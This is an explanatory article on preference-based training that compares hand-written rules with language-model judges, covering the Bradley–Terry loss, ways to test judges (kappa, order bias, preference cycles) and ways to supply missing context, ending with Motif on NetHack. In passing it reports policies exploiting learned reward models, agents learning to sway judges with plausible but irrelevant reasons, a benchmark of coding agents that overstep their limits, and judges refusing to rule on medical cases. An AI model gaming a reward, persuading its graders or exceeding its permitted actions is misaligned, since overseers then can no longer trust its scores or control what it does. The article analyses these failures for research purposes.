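# Choosing between hand-written rules and language-model judges for preference feedback when the judge lacks context

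## How preference labels train an agent, and who can supply them

In preference-based training, a machine-learning system learns what to do from comparisons between behaviours. A labeller looks at two behaviours and picks the better one. A few hundred to many thousands of these choices replace the reward function, the formula that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to score each step. Developers train simulated robots, game-playing agents and chat assistants this way. People made the choices at first, but many developers now prompt a language model to make them or write a program that uses the environment's records to pick the better behaviour.

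In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of 1.7-second clips of an agent playing BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemy ships. They asked the contractors in which clip better things happened. If the agent hits an enemy ship in the left clip and gets shot in the right one, the contractor should pick the left one. The contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Each clip is a trajectory segment, a short stretch of the agent's observations and actions, and two segments with a label make a preference pair.

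### From a choice to a training signal

An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of play to learn a game, and nobody can judge all of it. So Christiano and colleagues trained two networks, a policy that chose the agent's moves and a reward model that learned from the labels how to score each step. While the policy played and adjusted to raise its predicted reward, the software picked pairs of clips for a labeller to compare, and the reward model adjusted to fit all the labels so far. The labellers had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

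The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) for the total score that the reward model gives to clip A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

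Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the label:

$$\text{loss} = -\mu \log P - (1 - \mu)\log(1 - P)$$

Here P is the predicted probability that A wins, and μ is 1 if the label favours A, 0 if it favours B and ½ for a tie. Christiano and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers from the data. These abstentions differ from ties, which still pull the two scores together.

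Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then P = 0.731. The loss is 0.313 if the label favors A and 1.313 if it favors B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is P − μ, which is −0.269 for a label favoring A and +0.731 for a label favoring B. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore pushes it about 2.7 times as hard as one that agrees, which is desirable when the label is right.

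Scattered labelling mistakes weaken the training signal, but a labeller who makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind reverses it, and more labels from the same source reinforce the reversal. Suppose A is better in every pair of a class that looks alike to the reward model. If the labeller picks A 75% of the time, the loss is lowest at P = 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. At 60% the gap shrinks to 0.41, and below 50% it changes sign, so the policy starts to learn the worse behaviour. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human slips by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and caps the loss from any one label at about 3.0. This assumption helps with occasional slips but doesn't correct a consistent misunderstanding.

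*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how a language model can learn from the same labels without a separate reward model. It replaced r in the loss with β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and a frozen reference model give to an answer, and β is a constant. Fitting the labels then directly makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

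### Who labels, and what they may not know

The loss does not depend on where the label came from. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to label a pair.

A language model can also label preferences when prompted. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) turned each user request and two candidate answers into a multiple-choice question about which answer was better according to a written principle, and used the model's choice as the label. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) queried the company's own model, DeepSeek-V3, four times about each pair, with the answers in random order, and averaged the four judgments. It then trained a reward model for helpfulness on only the 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed.

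The remaining supplier is a rule-based oracle, a fixed program, written by people, that labels pairs from recorded facts. "Oracle" means only that training treats the program's labels as correct. In research on control tasks, the oracle is usually a scripted teacher, which sums an existing reward function over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) falls between a language-model judge and a rule-based oracle. It had several language models each write a scoring program from a task description, then pooled the programs' scores into one label per pair. The language models supplied the criteria, but ordinary code read the trajectories.

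A labeler needs context, which means understanding how the environment works, seeing the relevant state, and knowing the goal. Christiano and colleagues encountered gaps in all three.

Contractors who labelled clips of Atari games might not know the games' rules or dynamics. Short clips often do not reveal what a game is about, so the instructions stressed that contractors should play the game for five minutes before labelling. A language model has probably read about BeamRider, but in a new or modified environment it is like a contractor who labels clips without having played the game.

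The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints, which a person watching a video cannot see. Two clips can therefore look equally good even if one robot strains its motors far more. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the tasks. That was reasonable in an experiment, but it would be less reasonable for real robots, whose motors cost money to replace.

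In the driving game Enduro, contractors normally had to favour clips in which the agent passed other cars. In a second version of the task, "even mode", they had to favour clips in which it stayed level with them. A clip of the agent overtaking a car is good under the first instruction and bad under the second, so a judge who isn't told the goal can't tell from the clip alone how to label it.

These gaps need different fixes. A more capable judge might work out the rules of a game from enough footage, but it cannot reliably recover a torque that the clip does not show, and it cannot distinguish ordinary Enduro from even mode unless someone tells it which applies. A rule-based oracle can read torques from the simulator. They are part of the privileged state, the facts that the simulator holds and that the policy, or a judge reading a transcript, does not see. But a rule-based oracle cannot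 detect the goal either, so a scripted teacher that compares game scores would still favour the overtaking car in even mode. A person has to know the goal when writing the rule, and the rule will not adjust if the goal later changes.

### A rule as reward and a rule as labeller

Anyone with a program that scores behaviour could use its score directly as the policy's reward, so why convert it into preferences first?

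When a rule can score outputs directly, there is often no good reason to convert it into preference labels and train a reward model on them. For mathematics, coding and logic problems, DeepSeek used rules directly as the reward. A program checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box, or ran the model's code against test cases. A second rule checked the format, and the two scores counted equally. Trained this way, without a reward model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, argues more generally that a program returns the same score every time,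 takes almost no resources to run, and lets developers work out what it pushes the model toward, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. Fitting a reward model to labels generated by a rule reintroduces those flaws.

There are five possible reasons to do it anyway, and they are not equally good.

A rule may rank outcomes without scoring them. For Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors comparing two clips to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, at how high the centre was. A program could apply this rule, but it wouldn't give each clip a score. Weighting the two measures would produce a score, but someone would have to decide how much height is worth a metre of progress.

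With rough ties there may be no faithful number at all. Let "roughly tied" mean within 0.6 metres, and take three invented clips:

| Clip | Distance to the right | Height of centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| B | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
| C | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |

B beats A on height, C beats B on height, and A beats C on distance. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. A reward model trained equally on the three pairs would give all three clips the same score. Preference labels can therefore express a rule that no reward function can, but training loses part of it, so it is worth checking the rule for cycles before producing thousands of labels.

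A rule that gives a usable numeric score sometimes trains an agent better when the score is used only to make comparisons. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that reward models fitted to comparisons worked much better than reward models fitted to the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied widely in scale. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, their agents even did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They tentatively suggest that this is because the learned reward also gives credit for steps that usually lead to reward. The advantage did not carry over to Atari, where agents trained on labels never caught up with agents trained on the game's reward in Space Invaders and Breakout. Someone with a numeric rule should probably try it as a reward first and treat comparisons as an experiment.

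Some rules can be computed only offline, from a finished recording or a log that arrives late. Wang and colleagues, for example, object that the reward functions behind scripted teachers score one step at a time and miss patterns over a whole trajectory, so they asked their language models for programs that score complete segments. Such rules don't always require preference labels, because a trainer can give a single reward at the end of an episode, as DeepSeek does when it checks a finished answer. Labels are useful here only if the check is too slow for the training loop or needs records that the loop cannot reach. A reward model can then learn from old, labelled recordings and score new behaviour as it happens.

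A better reason to turn rules into preference pairs is that the pairs can be mixed with other labels. Bai and colleagues combined a language model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness and trained one preference model, their name for a reward model, on both. Pairs made by a rule fit into such a collection just as easily. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes pairs in which the preferred answer to a mathematics problem is correct and the rejected one is not. He also describes pairs built around a constraint, such as a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, then labels the first poem as preferred. A team that trains by direct preference optimization has to convert its rules into pairs because the method accepts only pairs. Other teams can use the rules directly,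 as DeepSeek did when it applied rules to reasoning questions and reward models to general ones within the same run.

Finally, a rule may stand in for people in an experiment, which is mostly what scripted teachers are for. A researcher who wants to know how many labels an algorithm needs can generate them instantly from a known reward, then measure the trained agent against that same reward. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice a compromise and objects that it undermines the purpose of learning from preferences, which was to do without a hand-made reward. Wang and colleagues likewise regard scripted teachers as benchmarking tools that are unsuitable for real use. Both are right about deployment, at least for a teacher that only restates a reward the policy could have received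 directly. The objection is weaker for a rule that ranks outcomes nobody has managed to score.

### From synthetic labels to checked answers

Hand-written rules were an early source of preference labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran each of their benchmark tasks both with human labels and with synthetic labels from a scripted teacher. The classic recipe for language models is to fine-tune on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates this recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022. In December of that year, *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's, which reduced the human input on harmlessness to about ten written principles.

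The Tülu 3 project gave rule-checked rewards their present name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in November 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made them central to training in January 2025. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the training procedure is much the same as before, except that the reward model becomes optional. When DeepSeek trained a model on rules alone, the model's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at general writing. The final system therefore added a reward for staying in one language, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer exposure risked teaching the policy to exploit them.

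Language-model judges have since begun to supply the reward directly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a judge grades an answer against a list of explicit criteria and the grades add up to a score. This extends the approach to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the judge. Rule checks are also now routine in training language models. Andrej Karpathy, in a review that Willison (2025) quoted, called them the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes current training as a mixture of rewards, rubrics and tools in which learned and checked scoring are rarely cleanly separated.

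## Testing whether a judge understands the environment

An accuracy figure alone can't show whether a judge's mistakes are scattered or consistent. Before generating labels in bulk, a developer should therefore test the judge on cases with known answers:

1. Quiz the model on the environment's rules.
2. Choose preference pairs that range from obvious to difficult, with plenty of the rare bad cases.
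3. Get reference labels from experts or known outcomes.
4. Run the judge on every pair in both orders, several times.
5. Compare its labels with the reference labels and sort the errors by type.

### Choosing the questions and the cases

The quiz should use questions whose answers the developer can look up. *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that coaches players of a commercial open-world game. A program checks whether the player has the characters each reply recommends, whether the skills belong to those characters, whether claims about which character counters which match a reference table, and whether the player has the resources for the suggested abilities. Any of these checks would make a good quiz question. Each is worth asking twice, first without the player's records and the reference table, and then with them attached. A judge that succeeds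 only the second time lacks the facts but can use them when they are provided.

Easy pairs are ones that any regular player would label the same way. Hard pairs help measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. This bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), so a test made only of easy pairs will understate it.

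The test cases should come from the environment itself, because results on public benchmarks transfer badly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which compares chat answers, and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

Some cases should also come in matched sets. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of the player's state for each of 36 coaching turns in which the right advice depended on a resource. The player met the resource requirement in one version, did not meet it in another, and might have met it in the third. They used these to test the coach, but a developer can test a judge the same way by keeping the reply fixed and changing the state. If the correct verdict changes but the judge's doesn't, the judge is not using the state.

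### Getting reference labels

At least two people should label each case independently, because their agreement shows how much anyone can reasonably expect of a judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,458 cases, all labeled by both a hired team and an internal group. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

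How well a judge scores can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Testing a judge against known outcomes costs less than testing it against expert labels, but the program that detects the outcomes may be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the official rule-based checks of several web-agent benchmarks with expert labels and found that the checks recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. A judge that correctly recognised the other successes would have been marked wrong on them if tested against those checks.

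A third option is to break a correct run in one place, so the developer knows exactly what is wrong with it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built 300 faulty runs of a simulated customer-support desk this way and kept the correct run each came from for comparison.

### Why 89% agreement can be a weak result

In the TactiNavi study, game experts marked coaching replies as correct or incorrect. A judge running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked the same replies, with access to the recorded context, tool outputs and game data, and agreed with the experts on 89.0% of them. But the experts found only 12.3% of the replies wrong, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them on 87.7%.

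The test set contained 154 replies, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Judge: incorrect | Judge: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: incorrect | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Experts: correct | 8 | 127 | 135 |
| Total | 18 | 136 | 154 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their overall rates of "correct" and "incorrect" but assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For TactiNavi,

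$$p_e = \frac{136}{154}\cdot\frac{135}{154} + \frac{18}{154}\cdot\frac{19}{154} = 0.789, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.890 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} = 0.48$$

A judge that always answers "correct" has a kappa of 0. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.69, so the real judge's kappa was well above chance but well below the experts'.

Precision and recall describe the errors more directly. The judge's precision was 55.6%, because 10 of the 18 replies it flagged were wrong. Its recall was 52.6%, because it caught 10 of the 19 wrong replies. With so few wrong replies, the 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 29% to 76%, so the test needs more of them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a nearly balanced set of 492 successful and 439 failed runs.

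A balanced set makes precision look better than it will be in use, though. If b is the share of bad cases, R the recall and F the share of good cases that the judge wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

The TactiNavi judge has F = 8/135, or 5.9%. Its precision would be 90% on a set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, but 15% if only 2% of replies were bad. Developers should measure R and F on the enriched test set, then calculate precision for the mix of good and bad replies they expect.

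Kappa can also be near zero despite high agreement when bad cases are very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 for Gemini-3-Flash on improper file reading but −0.01 on damage to the environment, and attributes the low score largely to the scarcity of violations. Suppose experts find five bad cases in 1,000 and the judge flags five different ones. They agree on 99% of cases, yet kappa is about −0.005. That score seems fair to me for a judge that missed every bad case, but five cases are too few to show how many of the next hundred bad cases it would catch.

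Liu and colleagues also combined the judge with their four programmed checks, and agreement fell to 85.7%. The checks can only change a "correct" to an "incorrect", so they must have flagged more replies the experts accepted than replies the experts rejected. Either the checks were too strict or the experts missed something, and finding out which would require rereading those replies.

### What those errors would do to training

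If developers fine-tuned the coach only on replies that this judge approved, they would keep 136 replies, 9 of them wrong. The error rate in the training data would fall from 12.3% to 6.6%.

Preference pairs would be noisier. Suppose the developers pair replies at random, prefer an approved reply to a flagged one, and record a tie otherwise. If the judge's mistakes on the two replies are independent, 1,000 pairs would give about 206 preferences. In 107 of them, the preferred reply would be correct and the other wrong, and in 6 it would be the reverse. In the remaining 93, the experts would have graded both replies the same. Another 103 pairs would be recorded as ties even though one reply was correct and the other wrong.

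That signal still points in the right direction on average, but the judge's mistakes are not independent. If most of the nine missed errors concern one game mechanic, the coach gets almost no correction on that mechanic, and reinforcement learning will favour the error wherever it makes advice sound better. The judge also raised more false alarms on long replies and missed more errors in short ones, so the coach could raise its score by writing less. The judge runs on the same model as the coach, so it may share the misunderstandings that caused the coach's errors.

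### Order, repetition and cycles

A judge can give the same label every time and still be responding to the order of the answers. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95. But when each pair appeared in both orders, their rates of choosing the first answer differed from one half by 0.192 and 0.125. If there were no ties, 0.192 means that Qwen's choice flipped with the order on at least 38% of pairs. For two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the rates differed from one half by only 0.002 and 0.004.

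Counting how often the judge's verdict on each pair flips when the order is swapped is better than relying on the average, because opposite biases cancel. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, yet order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29 when each question was tested separately. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order led to inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. When the order is random, these flips add noise to training. If the software always puts the newer policy's behaviour second, they become a consistent preference for or against that policy.

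Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. When the TactiNavi developers reran their unchanged coach on turns that had failed, 38.4% of the new replies passed. A developer who edits a judge's prompt to fix some failures should therefore rerun the old prompt on the same cases, or chance improvements will look like effects of the edit. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three to five runs improved accuracy, but that more votes added little, since they can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

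Finally, the judge should compare every pair within some groups of three or more behaviours, to reveal any cycles in its preferences like the one among the three Hopper clips. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the conflict detection rate as the share of groups that contain at least one cycle. The rate averaged 4.9% across the judges they tested on a public benchmark. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, 6.7%, despite its strong accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate and poor accuracy.

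A random judge would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three answers, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. The rate rises with the size of the group, so judges need to be compared on groups of equal size. A low rate proves little by itself, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Order bias can also create cycles, so it makes sense to deal with order first. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared trios of models with clearly different strengths and trios in which two models were nearly equal. The same design would show a developer whether cycles occur only in close calls, where they do less harm.

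### Which context is missing

Each of the three gaps in context leaves a different pattern:

| Missing context | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|
| How the environment works | Wrong quiz answers from memory, and errors on easy pairs that cluster around one rule |
| Sight of the relevant state | Good quiz answers, but the same verdict on cases that differ only in a fact the judge can't see |
| The goal | Labels that stay the same when the goal changes |

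A missing goal is the simplest kind of missing context to test. A judge could label the same Enduro clips twice, once with the goal of overtaking other cars and once with the goal of staying level with them. A judge that ignores the stated goal would do well on the first set of labels and have a kappa below zero on the second. Each set needs its own score, because the average of the two would look like guessing.

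Missing state is harder to spot, as in Mohammadi's support desk, where the agent must confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If the agent skips the check but refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi subtracts the second rate from the first and calls the difference paired discrimination, which here was zero.

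When the same model then read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction mattered too, because when the model saw every step but had to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters still failed when it could see the state. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean one, so a developer who measured only recall would miss the problem.

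A judge that can't see enough should abstain. The test should include cases that nobody could label from the judge's input, so that the developer can compare the abstention rate on these with the rate on answerable cases. Accuracy on the labelled pairs means little without knowing what share of pairs the judge labelled. It also matters which kinds of cases the judge abstains on. In a study of game rulings, *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Claude models refused to rule on 43 samples, mostly involving medicine. That is a tiny share of the total, but an agent trained on such labels would get less feedback on medicine than on anything else.

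### Judges that have the facts and still misapply them

Judges still make some errors when they have all the context they need. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, a judge reads a task, a model's output and one written criterion, and decides whether the output meets the criterion. The outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and full records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400. In the coding part, 698 of the 843 correct answers are "yes", so a judge that always said yes would be 83% accurate. Peng and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases, which gives that judge 50%. The TactiNavi judge would score about 73% by the same measure.

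Among 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding with 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges were about as reliable as trained people. The other models' scores varied more, both from model to model and across types of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about the coding agent's planning but 72.1% on those about its use of tools.

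Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts an output that meets only part of the criterion, so training on its verdicts rewards incomplete work. In one stylised example, the assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but discloses a hidden instruction in the refusal. The criterion is whether the assistant kept the instruction hidden, and the judge answers yes because the key stayed secret. In requirement expansion, the judge rejects an output for lacking something the criterion doesn't require, and training on those verdicts teaches the policy to add things nobody wanted.

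Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely made the same mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding, while the other two tended to be too lenient. A test result therefore applies only to the judge tested, and a team that changes models should run the test again even if the new model has the same overall score. The test should also use the prompt format planned for training. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding criteria into one request, every model they tried lost accuracy, often by more than ten points.

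Persuasive wording causes another kind of error. In Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game, a referee called the Keeper decides whether an action is risky enough to need a dice roll. Chen and colleagues tested 22 models on 5,376 samples, each containing a true description of the situation and the player's account of the action. Three language models wrote the samples, and experienced human players and Keepers reviewed them. The rules required a roll in 4,608 samples and no roll in the other 768.

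On average the models wrongly waived a required roll in 9.26% of cases and wrongly demanded one in 0.08%. The overall failure rate depended heavily on how the player described the action:

| Player's wording | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 3.63% |
| Plays down the risk | 6.78% |
| Claims expertise | 9.58% |
| Gives a plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.05% |

An irrelevant reason might be that the wall has rough bricks, so climbing it will be easy. This kind of wording raised GPT-5.4's failure rate from 8.33% to 43.14%. A program that always demanded a roll would fail on 14.3% of the samples, a lower rate than four of the 22 models had. The best models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, failed on 2.47% and 3.11%.

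A quiz would probably have missed this weakness, because the models usually understood what an action involved. When they correctly called for a roll, they named the wrong skill only 5.64% of the time. Nearly all the errors favour the player, so an agent trained on these rulings could learn to justify its actions instead of choosing better ones. A developer can test a judge for this weakness by adding confident but irrelevant explanations to easy cases and seeing whether the labels change.

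The samples should come from several writers. Samples written by Gemini 3.5 Flash produced an average failure rate of 17.00%, compared with 2.11% for those written by GPT-5.4. Even with plain wording, the tested models waived required rolls in 6.71% of the Gemini samples and 0.34% of the GPT samples, so the situations themselves also differed in difficulty or clarity. A developer who used only GPT-5.4 to write the test would have concluded that there was hardly a problem.

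### How good is good enough?

No single kappa value separates good judges from bad ones, and researchers' labels for these values are too inconsistent to help much. *AppellateGen* (2026), which compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 cases, calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial" agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which had judges assess replies to users showing signs of psychosis, calls 0.56 "moderate".

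A better standard is how well the experts agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calculates kappa for all ten pairs of its five annotators and checks where the judge's confidence interval falls in the range of those values. The judge in *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, did well by this standard. Its average kappa with the experts was 0.646, compared with 0.696 between experts and roughly zero between experts and a random judge.

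Comparing a judge with experts doesn't work when the experts disagree too much with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two judges had average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with experts on science answers, but the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.48. The researchers had set minimum levels of expert agreement in advance. The experts fell short, so the researchers declined to call either judge adequate. I think they were right, because agreement with experts who disagree this much can't show that a judge is correct.

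Disagreement among experts may also be concentrated in a few cases. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models graded 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The models agreed with each other much more than the examiners did, but most of the gap came from three answers on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those answers, the two panels were about equally consistent. Cases like these are poor tests of a judge, and someone should settle the rule before anyone trains on them.

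An overall score can hide a judge's weakness on the criterion that matters most. In the psychosis study, three judges' overall agreement with the human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75, but their agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team that cares most about one kind of failure needs a separate score for it, based on enough examples of that failure to be meaningful.

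Judges do well in many familiar domains. Across 13 healthcare studies, they agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Norman and colleagues measured kappas of 0.84 and 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench and RewardBench, and 0.88 on both for Claude Opus 4.6. No judge exceeded 0.51 on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences among chat answers, but people often disagree with each other about those too. If a judge comes close to careful experts, catches most of the bad cases and keeps its verdicts when the order or wording changes, a hand-written rule will add little. If it falls short only where it lacked a fact or an instruction, supplying what was missing and repeating the test will usually take less work than writing a rule.

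## Giving the judge the missing context

A developer can repair a judge's context in six ways, which run here from the least work to the most:

| Repair | Gap it fills |
|---|---|
| State the goal | The goal |
| Add a few hints about the domain | How the environment works, and often the goal too |
| Supply the rules or a reference answer | How the environment works |
| Write hidden state into the prompt as text | Sight of the relevant state |
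| Give the judge tools | Sight of the relevant state |
| Fine-tune the judge on data from the environment | How the environment works, and how to read what it shows |

The first three repairs need only a longer prompt. Text descriptions and tools need software, and fine-tuning needs both software and training data. It makes sense to repeat the test after each one and stop when the judge passes.

### State the goal

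*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that people comparing pairs of chat answers agree with each other on only about 65% of pairs. It attributes much of the disagreement to questions that leave out who is asking and why. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

They split a judge's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between two behaviours and Δ̂ the judge's estimate of it. Let c be the real goal and ĉ the goal that the judge assumes. Then

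$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the judge's error when it is given the correct goal. The second is the error from using the wrong goal. For example, the judge might compare the Enduro clip in which the agent overtakes a car with a clip in which the agent stays level. In even mode the true difference might be −2.0. A judge given the even-mode goal estimates −1.7, and a judge using the ordinary Enduro goal estimates +2.0. The second judge's total error is 4.0, of which 3.7 comes from using the wrong goal, so adding one sentence to the prompt that states the correct goal would remove most of the error.

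To test whether models use such a sentence, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 samples in which the stated context determines which response is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors an essay that gives nutritional facts and history, and the other favors one that considers the economic effect on the food industry. Each context is paired with one that reverses the preference, so a judge that ignores the context can only guess. Existing models did better with the context than without it, but sometimes didn't fully use it. Specific criteria helped more than descriptions of the user's situation, which helped more than a general profile of the user. A criterion such as "Prefer the clip in which the car stays level with the others" is therefore likely to work better than a paragraph about the designers' goals.

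The sentence has to come from someone who knows the goal. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks for clarity, without using human labels, and five judges applied the edited versions. The judges agreed with each other more often, but agreed with people no more often than before. A likely explanation is that an editor who doesn't know what an ambiguous guideline meant can still pick one reading and state it clearly, and the judges then all follow it. So higher agreement between judges is weak evidence that a new prompt has fixed anything.

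### Motif: a judge that had read about the game

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack using the preferences of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released that year. NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects useful objects. It has hundreds of kinds of monsters, and a player who dies must start again, so it looks like a bad place for an off-the-shelf judge.

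The method has three stages. In the first, the researchers collected about ten million observations from agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs from them. NetHack displays a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" For each pair, Llama 2 received only the two messages. The researchers prompted it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose the first, the second or neither. A program searched each reply for the choice and prompted the model again if it found none. About 90% of replies contained a usable choice. The researchers dropped a pair if the second attempt also failed.

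Second, they trained a small reward model on the choices, using the same cross-entropy loss as Christiano and colleagues. They counted "neither" as a tie, although they had offered it partly so that the judge could decline when unsure. Training therefore pushed the two scores in an uncertain pair closer together, whereas Christiano and colleagues would have discarded the pair.

Third, an agent learned to play by raising the reward, after one adjustment. If r(m) is the reward model's score for message m and N(m) is the number of times that the message has appeared in the current game, the agent received

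$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \text{ is at or above the median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A message is worth 1/8 of its original value at a count of two and 1/27 at a count of three. The cut-off at the median removes noise from doubtful labels, but it also means the agent never loses reward for a bad event.

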